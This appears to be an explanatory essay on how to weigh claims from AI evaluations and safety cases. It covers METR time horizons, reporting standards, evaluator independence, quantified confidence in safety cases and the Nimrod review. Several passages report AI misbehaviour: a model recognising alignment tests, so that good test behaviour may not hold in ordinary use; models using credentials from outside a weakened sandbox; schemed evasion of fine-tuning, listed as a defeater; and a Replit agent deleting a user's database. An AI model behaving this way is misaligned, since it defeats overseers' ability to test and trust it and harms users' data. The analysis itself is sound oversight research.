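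METR calculates the interval by random resampling, as Kumar and colleagues did for their registry, but draws task families first, then tasks, then attempts. The interval is wide mainly because few tasks are long enough to test a strong model. METR has no task longer than 30 hours, so the 66-hour upper end of Opus 4.6's interval is more than twice the length of any task the model was tested on. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that one important range of lengths had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could change a model's estimate noticeably.

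The interval also doesn't account for several choices that others might reasonably have made differently. METR tried some of the alternatives, and ErnestScribbler (2026) tried another in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Leave out the tasks that are public | Opus 4.6 falls to about 7 hours |
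| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | Recent models fall by 10 to 15 per cent |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Leading models may fall by about 30 per cent, though 0 or 60 is possible |
| Take account of people who failed the task | Horizons rise by 28 to 47 per cent |

The first change improves the model's record but lowers its estimated 50 per cent horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which moved the point where it crosses 50 per cent to longer tasks. METR (2026) notes a similar problem with the 80 per cent horizon, which comes from the same two-parameter curve and so is not an independent estimate. Improving on long tasks can therefore lower a model's 80 per cent horizon.

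A model may have seen the answers to the public tasks. Five of these tasks come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and Opus 4.6 did much better on them than its predecessor had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the model did well on similar problems elsewhere, and sees this as a sign of how much a few tasks can affect the results.

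The measured times for humans to complete tasks contain large errors. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length. The longest tasks probably look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. Most of METR's alternative analyses still gave results inside the published interval, which supports publishing such a wide one.

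Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. An increase in a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

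The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, even though a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were double its true value, the true horizons would be half those reported, but the growth rate would be the same. An error that grew with task length would change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months under steady exponential growth, but shows that four different growth curves fit METR's data equally well and give different forecasts.

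The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how difficult the tasks are. They don't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours or replace a person for a day and a half, as readers often assume. Models usually finish the tasks faster than people do. The people METR times come to each task without background knowledge, like a new freelancer, and an employee who knows the project would be quicker. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a result that a program can check, which is unusual in most jobs.

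In November 2026 METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes as harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models still improved exponentially on tasks that a program can check. But METR's staff judged AI evaluations designed by models and found none useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 came close, reaching "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

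*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons of this kind with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the comparison, since the benchmark figures are extrapolations from Epoch's index and the companies measured different kinds of work in different ways. But an error of a factor of two or three in METR's method could not explain all of it. A horizon measured on tidy, checkable tasks is weak evidence about how long a job the model can do in an office.

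### What a report should disclose

A reader can make these judgements only if the report gives enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria, written with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its first version covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

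The report should give the exact model version, the number of questions, how many times the testers ran the test, and how uncertain the result is. It should also state how the testers elicited the model's performance and which safeguards were active. Safeguards matter because a model may score low on dangerous questions by refusing to answer them, and it may become dangerous if someone gets around the refusals.

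Another criterion requires the report to state whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has a worrying capability, or lacks it. For full marks, the report must give the scores that would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, explain why, and say whether the testers chose those scores before running the test. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of a multiple-choice test on solving laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60 per cent. Since answering the questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60 very likely lacks the capability. A score above 60 is only minor evidence that the model has it, because the model might do well on the test and still be useless in a laboratory.

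Choosing the threshold beforehand matters because a company that has already seen a score of 63 will be tempted to find reasons why 65 is the worrying level. STREAM's criteria also include reporting what findings would overturn the conclusion and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. Where publishing a detail would help an attacker, the company can show it to an independent body, which then confirms having seen it. But a report could meet all 28 criteria and still describe a bad test, since STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting.

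Few reports come close to this standard. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public tool that gathers test results from leaderboards and other sources and gives a warning when important information is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The tool adds four signals to each result:

- **Reproducibility** covers whether the record includes the settings that someone would need to run the test again.
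- **Completeness** covers how much of the benchmark's documentation exists.
- **Provenance** covers whether the developer or someone else reported the result.
- **Comparability** covers whether results from different set-ups or different testers diverge.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one basic setting, such as the limit on the length of the model's answer. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. When different organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the tool applies the same threshold to tests of every size. Some of the missing settings may be recorded in documents that the tool does not read.

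Unlike STREAM, the cards don't require anyone to fill in a form. Software assembles them from published information, so gaps become visible without the developer's cooperation. Readers without technical training see the warnings as sentences, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Jo and Wilson propose a different document, also called an Evaluation Card, in which the testers explain what a higher score should mean, what they held constant and whether another reasonable method would give the same answer.

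Reports of test results often omit even a simple margin of error. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave only a *point estimate*, a single figure with no indication of how much it might vary. These were tests of fairness, so the proportion for capability tests may differ.

The same paper shows why a margin of error is necessary but not sufficient. It reanalysed a language model's rankings of CVs, treating a ranking as discriminatory if one group's selection rate was less than 80 per cent of the other's. It found that 55 per cent of the rankings were discriminatory, with a narrow interval of 54 to 57. With a threshold of 67 per cent, which is also reasonable, the figure fell to 21 per cent. The interval accurately reflected chance variation but not the choice of threshold, which affected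 the result far more.

### Who ran the test, and who could edit the report

The tester is also a source, and a developer testing its own model has a stake in the result. An outside tester has less reason to favor the model but may depend on the developer for access, information and permission to publish.

METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 shows how much an outside evaluation can depend on the developer. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to the model, including its visible reasoning, and ran a small number of tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and on what it knew about earlier models. Anthropic did not pay METR. METR wrote the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's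 system card.

METR disclosed all this at the top of its summary, as it did for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. A reader who learns only that an outside evaluator assessed the model would not know this. Any agreement between METR and Anthropic about the model's capabilities comes partly from Anthropic's own figures.

Two arrangements from the autumn of 2026 give evaluators much more access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

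| Arrangement | What the tester can see | Who controls the report |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests its own model | Everything | The developer |
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | Ten working days with the model, plus information that Anthropic supplied | METR wrote it; Anthropic could edit; METR approved the final text |
| METR inside Anthropic | Access like an employee's | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
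| Four organisations inside OpenAI | Whatever falls within each one's agreed scope | The evaluators; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Letting a company redact a report is less dangerous than letting it edit one, because readers can see that something is missing, though not whether it would have changed their minds. In November METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of research at Anthropic. Newsroom America calls the study heavily redacted. An evaluator can help by stating beside each gap what kind of information the company removed and whether the evaluator's conclusion depends on it. Delays can also matter, because if a report on a dangerous behaviour appears three months after the model's release, the customers who needed it have already made their decisions.

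Embedding evaluators in a company also has a drawback. After months there, they may come to like their colleagues or worry about losing their place, and bank examiners face the same pressure. A reader should therefore give more weight to an embedded evaluator's account of what it saw than to its general verdict on the company, much as a developer's claims receive different letter grades.

### Models that recognise a test

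A test of how a model behaves is useful only if the model would behave the same way outside the test. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation.

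Suppose the institute had run 100 scenarios and the model had behaved well in all of them. The usual calculation would put the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour at about 3 per cent. But if suspecting a test can change the model's behaviour, only the four scenarios in which it showed no suspicion are good evidence about ordinary use, and the same calculation on four clean results gives an upper bound of 53 per cent.

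A model that considers the possibility of a test has not necessarily concluded that it is in one, so the suspicion may not matter. If the model raises the same possibility just as often when working for ordinary customers, its behaviour in tests may represent its normal behaviour quite well. The 96 per cent figure would be easier to interpret beside the rate in real use. However, evaluators can count only the suspicions that appear in the model's text, and a model may respond to signs of a test without writing anything about them.

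Anthropic's own tests have the same ambiguity. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely. The model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. The new model may be much better behaved, or it may be better at recognising tests. Anthropic says that the model voices suspicion of a test more often than its other recent models do, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

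A model's awareness that it is being tested affects some claims more than others. If a model solves a hard problem, it has that capability whether or not it knew it was being tested. Test awareness casts more doubt on the claim that a model cannot do something, because it might have held back, and on the claim that it does not do something, because it might behave differently when nobody seems to be checking. Safety cases often rely on these two kinds of claim. Evaluators can test for the effect by running matched scenarios that differ only in how realistic they look. A large difference in behaviour would show that test awareness matters, but a small one could also mean that the model recognised both versions as tests.

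### "The AI did it"

Claims about AI discoveries also raise the question of how much of the work the AI did. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. By early October nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested (CNN, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026). Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that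 its biology team cannot read them (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

"Claude discovered a new CRISPR-like system" contains several claims. The best supported is that the system exists. Researchers can look for it in the same databases, and if the Copenhagen team found it separately, its work is a second source for the claim. But the same work weakens the claim that Claude was first. The claim that Claude found the system without help from the Copenhagen results depends mostly on Anthropic's statement that the results did not reach Claude through training or through staff reading the conversations, and Anthropic wants the credit. Mestre also has an interest, since the Copenhagen team would lose credit for years of work.

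The least settled question is whether the agents found the system on their own. People may have chosen the databases, described what an interesting result would look like, or picked this system out of hundreds of candidates. These are legitimate ways to elicit a capability, and the result would still show that Claude is useful to biologists. But it would support a claim about what experts can do with Claude, not about what Claude can do when a person merely asks for a discovery. To support the stronger claim, Anthropic could publish the instructions it gave the agents, a list of the points at which people intervened, and the number of searches that found nothing. Someone outside the company could then give a fresh set of agents the same instructions and databases and see whether they find the system again.

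Until then, an editor could write: *Anthropic reports that Claude agents found the system in a 21-hour search. A former Copenhagen researcher says that a team there had already found it. The two sides disagree about how far people guided the search.*

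## Confidence in a whole safety case

A test result usually supports only one step in a developer's argument that a model is safe to release. A safety case lays out the whole argument, and its readers have to judge how far to trust the conclusion when they have some doubt about each step.

### How a cyber inability case fits together

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have written a template for a *cyber inability* case. A developer who uses it argues that the model cannot give attackers meaningful help, so safety does not depend on safeguards or on the model's good behaviour. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to work out how confident a reader could be in the template's conclusion.

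The top-level claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two claims support it. The first is that the model would not make attackers who use known methods more dangerous, even without safeguards, and the second is that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. Further claims support these two, and evidence such as test results supports the lowest claims. Safety engineers call this way of laying out a case *claims, arguments, evidence*. The arguments are the reasons for thinking that the evidence or the lower claims support the claim above.

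Some links in a safety case are nearly certain. One piece of evidence in the template is a test on software vulnerabilities in which the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice. The claim about the score follows directly from the test. But the developer must then infer from the score what a real attacker could do with the model, and the strength of that inference depends on how well the testers elicited the model's abilities and chose the tasks.

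Other links split a claim into parts. Barrett and colleagues imagined a developer who commits to detecting a new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five, and the company must switch the model off within one more. The total stays within seven days only if each stage begins as soon as the last one ends. Engineers write a condition like this into the case as a *side-claim*, so that a reviewer knows to check whether it holds, for example over a public holiday.

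### Five claims at 95 per cent

Suppose a conclusion depends on five claims and the assessors are 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

If the assessors don't know how the five claims depend on one another, they can still calculate the lowest and highest possible chance that all five are true. Each claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false. If no two are ever false together, the chance that at least one is false is 25 per cent, the highest it can be, so the chance that all five are true is at least 75 per cent. It is at most 95 per cent, which is the figure if the claims are always true or false together.

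If assessors are 95 per cent sure of each of five claims, the probability that all five are true is close to the minimum possible when the claims are independent. With 20 such claims, the probability that all are true is 36 per cent if they are independent, but it could be as low as zero if they are not. To be 95 per cent sure of all five claims when they are independent, the assessors would have to be 99 per cent sure of each.

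The 77 per cent is the chance that the whole argument holds. If one of the claims is false, the model might still be of no use to attackers. The result therefore means that in up to 23 per cent of cases the developer would need some other reason for thinking the model safe, not that there is a 23 per cent chance of harm.

### Reasons an argument might fail

Safety engineers call a reason for doubting part of a case a *defeater*. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a report that criminals have used the model to break into a company. An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for example because a tool the testers gave the model was broken. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if accurate, supports the claim. For example, the model may have scored no higher than an apprentice, but on tasks that have little to do with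 what attackers need.

Multiplying the confidence in each claim accounts only for the doubts that somebody has written down. Suppose five claims at 99 per cent give a total of 95 per cent, and nobody has considered that attackers might retrain the model on their own data. The total stays at 95 per cent however serious that possibility is. The developer can add a claim that the list of doubts is complete. If the assessors are 80 per cent sure of that claim, the total falls to 76 per cent, but the 80 per cent is a guess about things nobody has thought of.

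Under either calculation above, adding an uncertain claim lowers the total. A developer who looks hard for doubts will therefore tend to report a lower number than one who doesn't, and a reader who compares two cases by their numbers may prefer the worse one.

Barrett and colleagues recommend assigning the search for faults to people who want to find them, first inside the company and then outside it. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile defence system found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved in the review attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

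### A panel of language models

Barrett and colleagues followed Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for safety cases in general. Its users first build a logically sound argument, then search for defeaters and deal with them, and finally decide whether they can accept the remaining doubts. Until they deal with a defeater, they must treat the claim it affects and every claim above it as unsupported. They may also assign probabilities to the lowest claims and calculate a probability for the top one.

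Someone has to estimate the lowest-level probabilities, and human experts' estimates vary a great deal. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small language model, and gave the copies 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy estimated a probability, saw a summary of the others' answers, and then estimated again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. The final figure gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

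They first tried the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel gave fewer extreme probabilities than the Metaculus users and so was better calibrated, even though the users could draw on later news. They then asked the panel how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to turn out valid.

| Possible defeater | Panel's probability |
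|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks grow faster than monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores hide real abilities | 68% |
| Developers have reasons not to shut a model down | 67% |
| Evaluators under pressure choose biased tasks | 66% |
| Developers have a limited view of how others enhance the model | 62% |
| Models scheme and get round fine-tuning | 19% |

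When Barrett and colleagues ran the panel ten times, the answers for each defeater had a standard deviation of only four to seven points. The method is therefore repeatable, which is an advantage over human experts, but this is little evidence that the answers are right. Fifty copies of one model share the same training, so they are far from 50 independent sources. The Metaculus test offers limited reassurance because its questions had definite answers within months, while a defeater such as "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" may never have one. Seven of the eight probabilities lie within 11 points of one another, so they hardly help a developer decide which problem to tackle first.

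To show how doubts accumulate, Barrett and colleagues assigned made-up probabilities to the seven components of the seven-day undertaking: the three stages, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that the stages follow without delay. The probabilities were between 60 and 90 per cent. Multiplying all seven gives 17 per cent, and the lowest possible overall figure is zero. For 95 per cent overall, each component would have to be about 99.3 per cent certain. One component is a forecast that executives would switch off a profitable model within a day, and it is hard to imagine anyone being that sure of it.

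The undertaking is also only a small part of the full case. Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible numbers were very hard to obtain, for several reasons besides the multiplication. Assurance 2.0 has no fixed threshold for enough evidence. Shared staff and budgets make the stages depend on one another, and users can adjust the results by hand, which makes them harder to reproduce. A deeper problem is that nobody can estimate the harm from a new kind of attack that nobody has yet imagined. Many practitioners share these doubts. Other researchers interviewed 19 of them about safety cases, and 13 had a negative view of numerical methods while one had a positive view.

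Barrett and colleagues still recommend trying to quantify confidence, because the attempt exposes weak points, which improves the case. For executives, they suggest a diagram that separately rates the evidence, the reasoning and the agreement among outside reviewers, and shows the calculated confidence beside the ratings. If all three ratings are good but the calculated confidence is very low, the mismatch should at least prompt the executive to ask why.

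### Logic first, numbers second

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, argue that assessors should calculate a probability only after they have found the argument logically sound and dealt with the defeaters. This probability is an assessor's subjective degree of belief that a claim is true. Its main uses are to compare two versions of an argument, find the weakest parts, and decide where more evidence would be worth gathering.

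They now advise against multiplying the confidence levels of all the claims as a general rule, because the right calculation depends on how the claims support the conclusion. Three lower-level claims held with 90, 85 and 80 per cent confidence can give very different confidence in the conclusion.

| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, with no assumption about dependence | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | 55% |
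| All must be true, and they are independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80) ÷ 3 | 85% |
| Each is a separate check on the same danger, with independent errors | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 99.7% |

The last row describes backup evidence. If one method of checking software leaves 5 per cent doubt and an unrelated method leaves 10 per cent, the doubt after both is 0.5 per cent. A developer would therefore want to support an inability claim with, for example, both a set of tests and a trial in which human attackers use the model.

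But the choice of row now matters more than the numbers in it. A developer who describes three evaluations as separate checks gets 99.7 per cent, while a sceptic who thinks they may share a flaw can defend no more than 90 per cent, the figure for the best single evaluation. In AI testing the sceptic will often be right. For example, if the testers gave the model poor prompts, every test will have understated its ability. Bloomfield and Rushby's remedy is to add a side-claim that the checks are independent. If the assessors are only 90 per cent sure of that claim, the 99.5 per cent from the software example falls to 89.6 per cent.

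They found no better structure for the seven-day undertaking. Each stage depends on the one before, and its probability already assumes the earlier stages worked, so multiplying the probabilities is exactly right. They left out the side-claim about delays and got 22 per cent. The developer could raise that figure only with better evidence or a better plan.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that numbers have misled people. Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, engineers worried about how its seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that took too little account of unknowns. Words have also caused misunderstandings, as when officials interpreted "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

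### Objections from NASA

Graydon and Holloway examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety case in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (NASA report, 2016; journal paper, 2017). The proposers of most methods had offered a worked example with a plausible answer as evidence. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers stayed plausible. For nine of the twelve methods, they found inputs that produced an implausible answer.

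One example safety case is based on the argument that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. The conclusion depends on whether the list is complete. Yet when Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence in the list from 85 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from 89.5 to 86.4 per cent. Other methods let strong claims hide a weak one. For example, nineteen claims at 95 per cent and one at 5 per cent average 90.5 per cent, even if the weak claim is that the brakes work. An assessor can also change the average by dividing a strong claim into several smaller ones.

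Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these examples would never reach the calculation in Assurance 2.0, because nobody could judge a claim with 5 per cent confidence to be true, and the logical check would stop the case there. If somebody did the calculation with 0.01 per cent for the hazard list, their method would multiply by that figure and give 0.009 per cent. They call the example of the divided claim contrived, because each part of a divided test would deserve less confidence than the whole.

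The reply deals well with the extreme examples. It is weaker on the divided claim, where it relies on assessors lowering their figures by the right amount. It also does not answer Graydon and Holloway's main objection, that proponents have rarely tested whether the numbers are trustworthy in practice. Bloomfield and Rushby offer mostly examples of their own, and plausible examples cannot show that the numbers are trustworthy. A better test would give assessors old safety cases for systems whose later record is known, hide the record, and see whether the systems that failed get lower numbers. Until somebody does this, a calculated confidence is better used to find the weak parts of a case than to decide whether to release the system.

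### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan after fuel leaked or overflowed onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft had a safety case, which took nearly four years and, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, cost more than £400,000.

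Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the hot pipe was in both groups. But at handover meetings the company gave the impression that it had finished the job. The ministry's team then classed the fire hazard as "tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read the reports.

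The 30 years of flying were real evidence, but about a younger aircraft that was less heavily used until the late 1990s. In November 2004, before the team had finished the safety case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake-up call". People who have already decided that an aircraft is safe tend to treat a burst duct as something to repair, rather than as evidence that the aircraft may be unsafe.

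This case could have been stopped without calculating confidence. The number of hazards still open was reason enough, and under Assurance 2.0 the open fire hazard alone would have left the top-level claim unsupported. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, added that the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base had no part in writing the case, and that few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

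BAE Systems (2009) expressed deep regret for the deaths and said it had already applied the lessons of its mistakes. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them to think. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that authors would begin with what could go wrong, and he wanted front-line crews and maintainers to help write them. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to a December 2009 statement, but Feakins and colleagues report that it rejected risk cases.

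### Safety engineers on AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could repeat the Nimrod mistake, which safety engineers call "paper safety". They object that many AI safety cases begin only after training, and they also find faults in how people construct them. For example, the cyber inability template links evidence directly to the claim that the model creates no risk of new kinds of attack, without an argument explaining why the evidence is enough.

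The missing argument matters because without it, readers of the template have to work out for themselves which conditions the argument depends on. When Barrett and colleagues filled it in, they had to state that staff would react without delay and that executives would obey the emergency plan, and they listed a defeater for the second condition.

Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a model's life into separate cases, such as one for the early stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They argue that developers cannot justify safety cases by citing the success of such cases in other industries and then leave out the methods behind that success. They quote a critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues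 answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

AI safety cases can reasonably rely more heavily on tests than aircraft safety cases do, because engineers design an aircraft engine part by part, while a language model's abilities emerge from training and nobody can infer them from its design. But developers still make choices that affect safety, such as whether to leave material on chemical weapons out of the training data, and a safety case can include the reasons for them. The template is a sketch for discussion, and its authors may have expected others to fill in the missing argument. The criticism will be stronger against a finished case that a company uses to justify a release.

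### What stands behind "low risk"

Many more people outside a company will read the overall rating of its safety case than the case itself. In an October 2025 pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". In November 2026, Help Net Security reported, the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low".

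Anthropic gave both ratings in words, not probabilities, so a reader comparing them could conclude that the risk has risen, but not by how much. The ratings also cover different things. The 2025 report was about actions by the model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, while "unsafe high-stakes behaviour" could include much that falls short of one.

Standards for aircraft software and cars specify how much assurance each level of danger requires. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no such standard, so developers decide for themselves how much is enough. They suggest defining an unacceptable risk by a probability and an amount of harm, such as more than an X per cent chance of losses above Y billion dollars. A developer who did this would have to choose between a strong claim with modest support and a weaker claim with better support, a choice that is hidden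 when the risk is simply called "low".

A rating should also allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

The total risk is P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂, where P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose a developer's argument implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, a reader is 90 per cent confident in the argument, and the risk if it is wrong is 1 in 100. The total is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 10 per cent doubt. Reducing R₁ tenfold would hardly change it. Readers of a very reassuring rating therefore gain more from learning how the argument could fail than from knowing whether the company wrote "low" or "very low".

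Outside reviewers can help with that. METR reviewed the 2025 report and agreed with its overall rating but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5.2 nearly always considered whether it was in an alignment test. This finding is an undercutting defeater, because it weakens the link between good behaviour in tests and good behaviour in ordinary use. It reduces confidence in the "low" risk rating but does not by itself show that the risk is high.

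A reviewer may endorse a rating without agreeing on the risk. An evaluator and a developer can both accept "very low" when one means 1 in 1,000 and the other means 1 in 100,000, much as Kent's colleagues all approved "a serious possibility" with different odds in mind.

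## A marking scheme applied to three claims, and its limits

A reader who sees a risk rated "very low" can't tell what probability the writer had in mind or when anybody last checked the evidence. A short set of marks could give this information for every claim in the same order. The scheme proposed below is new, but its parts come from intelligence analysts, database editors and evaluators of AI models. Most of the parts have separate evidence behind them, but nobody has tested them together.

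| Mark | What the writer gives | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| First origin | Who first made the claim, how they knew, and what they stood to gain or lose | Officials did not know how much of the case for Iraq's mobile plants depended on Curveball |
| Independent origins | The number of first-hand sources that did not learn the claim from one another | The uranium story reached the CIA by two routes from one set of forged papers |
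| Status | For an event: alleged, admitted, officially found or contradicted. For a test result: measured. For the conclusion of an argument: argued | "Reportedly" covers everything from a rumour to a lawsuit |
| Likelihood | A word from Directive 203, with the writer's own range in brackets | Readers understood the words much better with a range beside them |
| Confidence | High, moderate or low, with the reason in the same sentence | Readers confused bare confidence levels with probabilities but made sensible use of explanations |
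| What would change the judgement | The evidence that could move the estimate, and who holds it | Obama could not judge the value of waiting from a probability alone |
| Last review | The date when somebody last checked the claim against its sources | "Permanent data loss" stayed in the OECD's entry although Lemkin had recovered his data |

The range in brackets is the writer's own estimate, not the official definition of the word. A writer who thinks a claim has a 70 to 80 per cent chance of being true writes "likely (70–80%)". If the range crosses the boundary between two words, the writer uses the word that covers the range's midpoint.

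### Three claims with their marks

| Mark | A Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Mythos 5.2 poses a low risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First origin | Lemkin, a paying user who saw the agent's messages but not Replit's logs, and who had lost work | ARC Prize, which sets the test and verified the score; OpenAI gains most from the result | Anthropic, which has full access to the model and sells it |
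| Independent origins | Two at most: Lemkin and Replit | One or two | One |
| Status | Admitted | Measured, on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models | Argued |
| Likelihood | Almost certain (98–99%) | Almost certain (97–99%) | No figure, because Anthropic rated the risk only in words |
| Confidence | High, because Replit admitted it against its own interest | High, because the organisation that sets the test checked the score | Low, because the model may have recognised the tests in which it behaved well |
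| What would change the judgement | Replit's logs, if they showed that something other than the agent ran the command | A scoring error, or a much lower score in a repeat run | Anthropic's records of how the model behaves in ordinary use |
| Last review | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026 | 5 December 2026; lapses if Anthropic changes the model or its safeguards |

Two careful raters could fill in this table differently. On the Replit claim, they would probably disagree about the word "production". Lemkin's data were real but the application was a demo, so a rater who thinks a production database must serve paying customers might put the likelihood below 50 per cent. Another, who thinks it means the database behind the live version, would keep it at 98. They agree about what happened, so they can settle the matter by changing the claim to "deleted the live records of a demo application".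 Raters should agree on the wording of a claim before they mark it.

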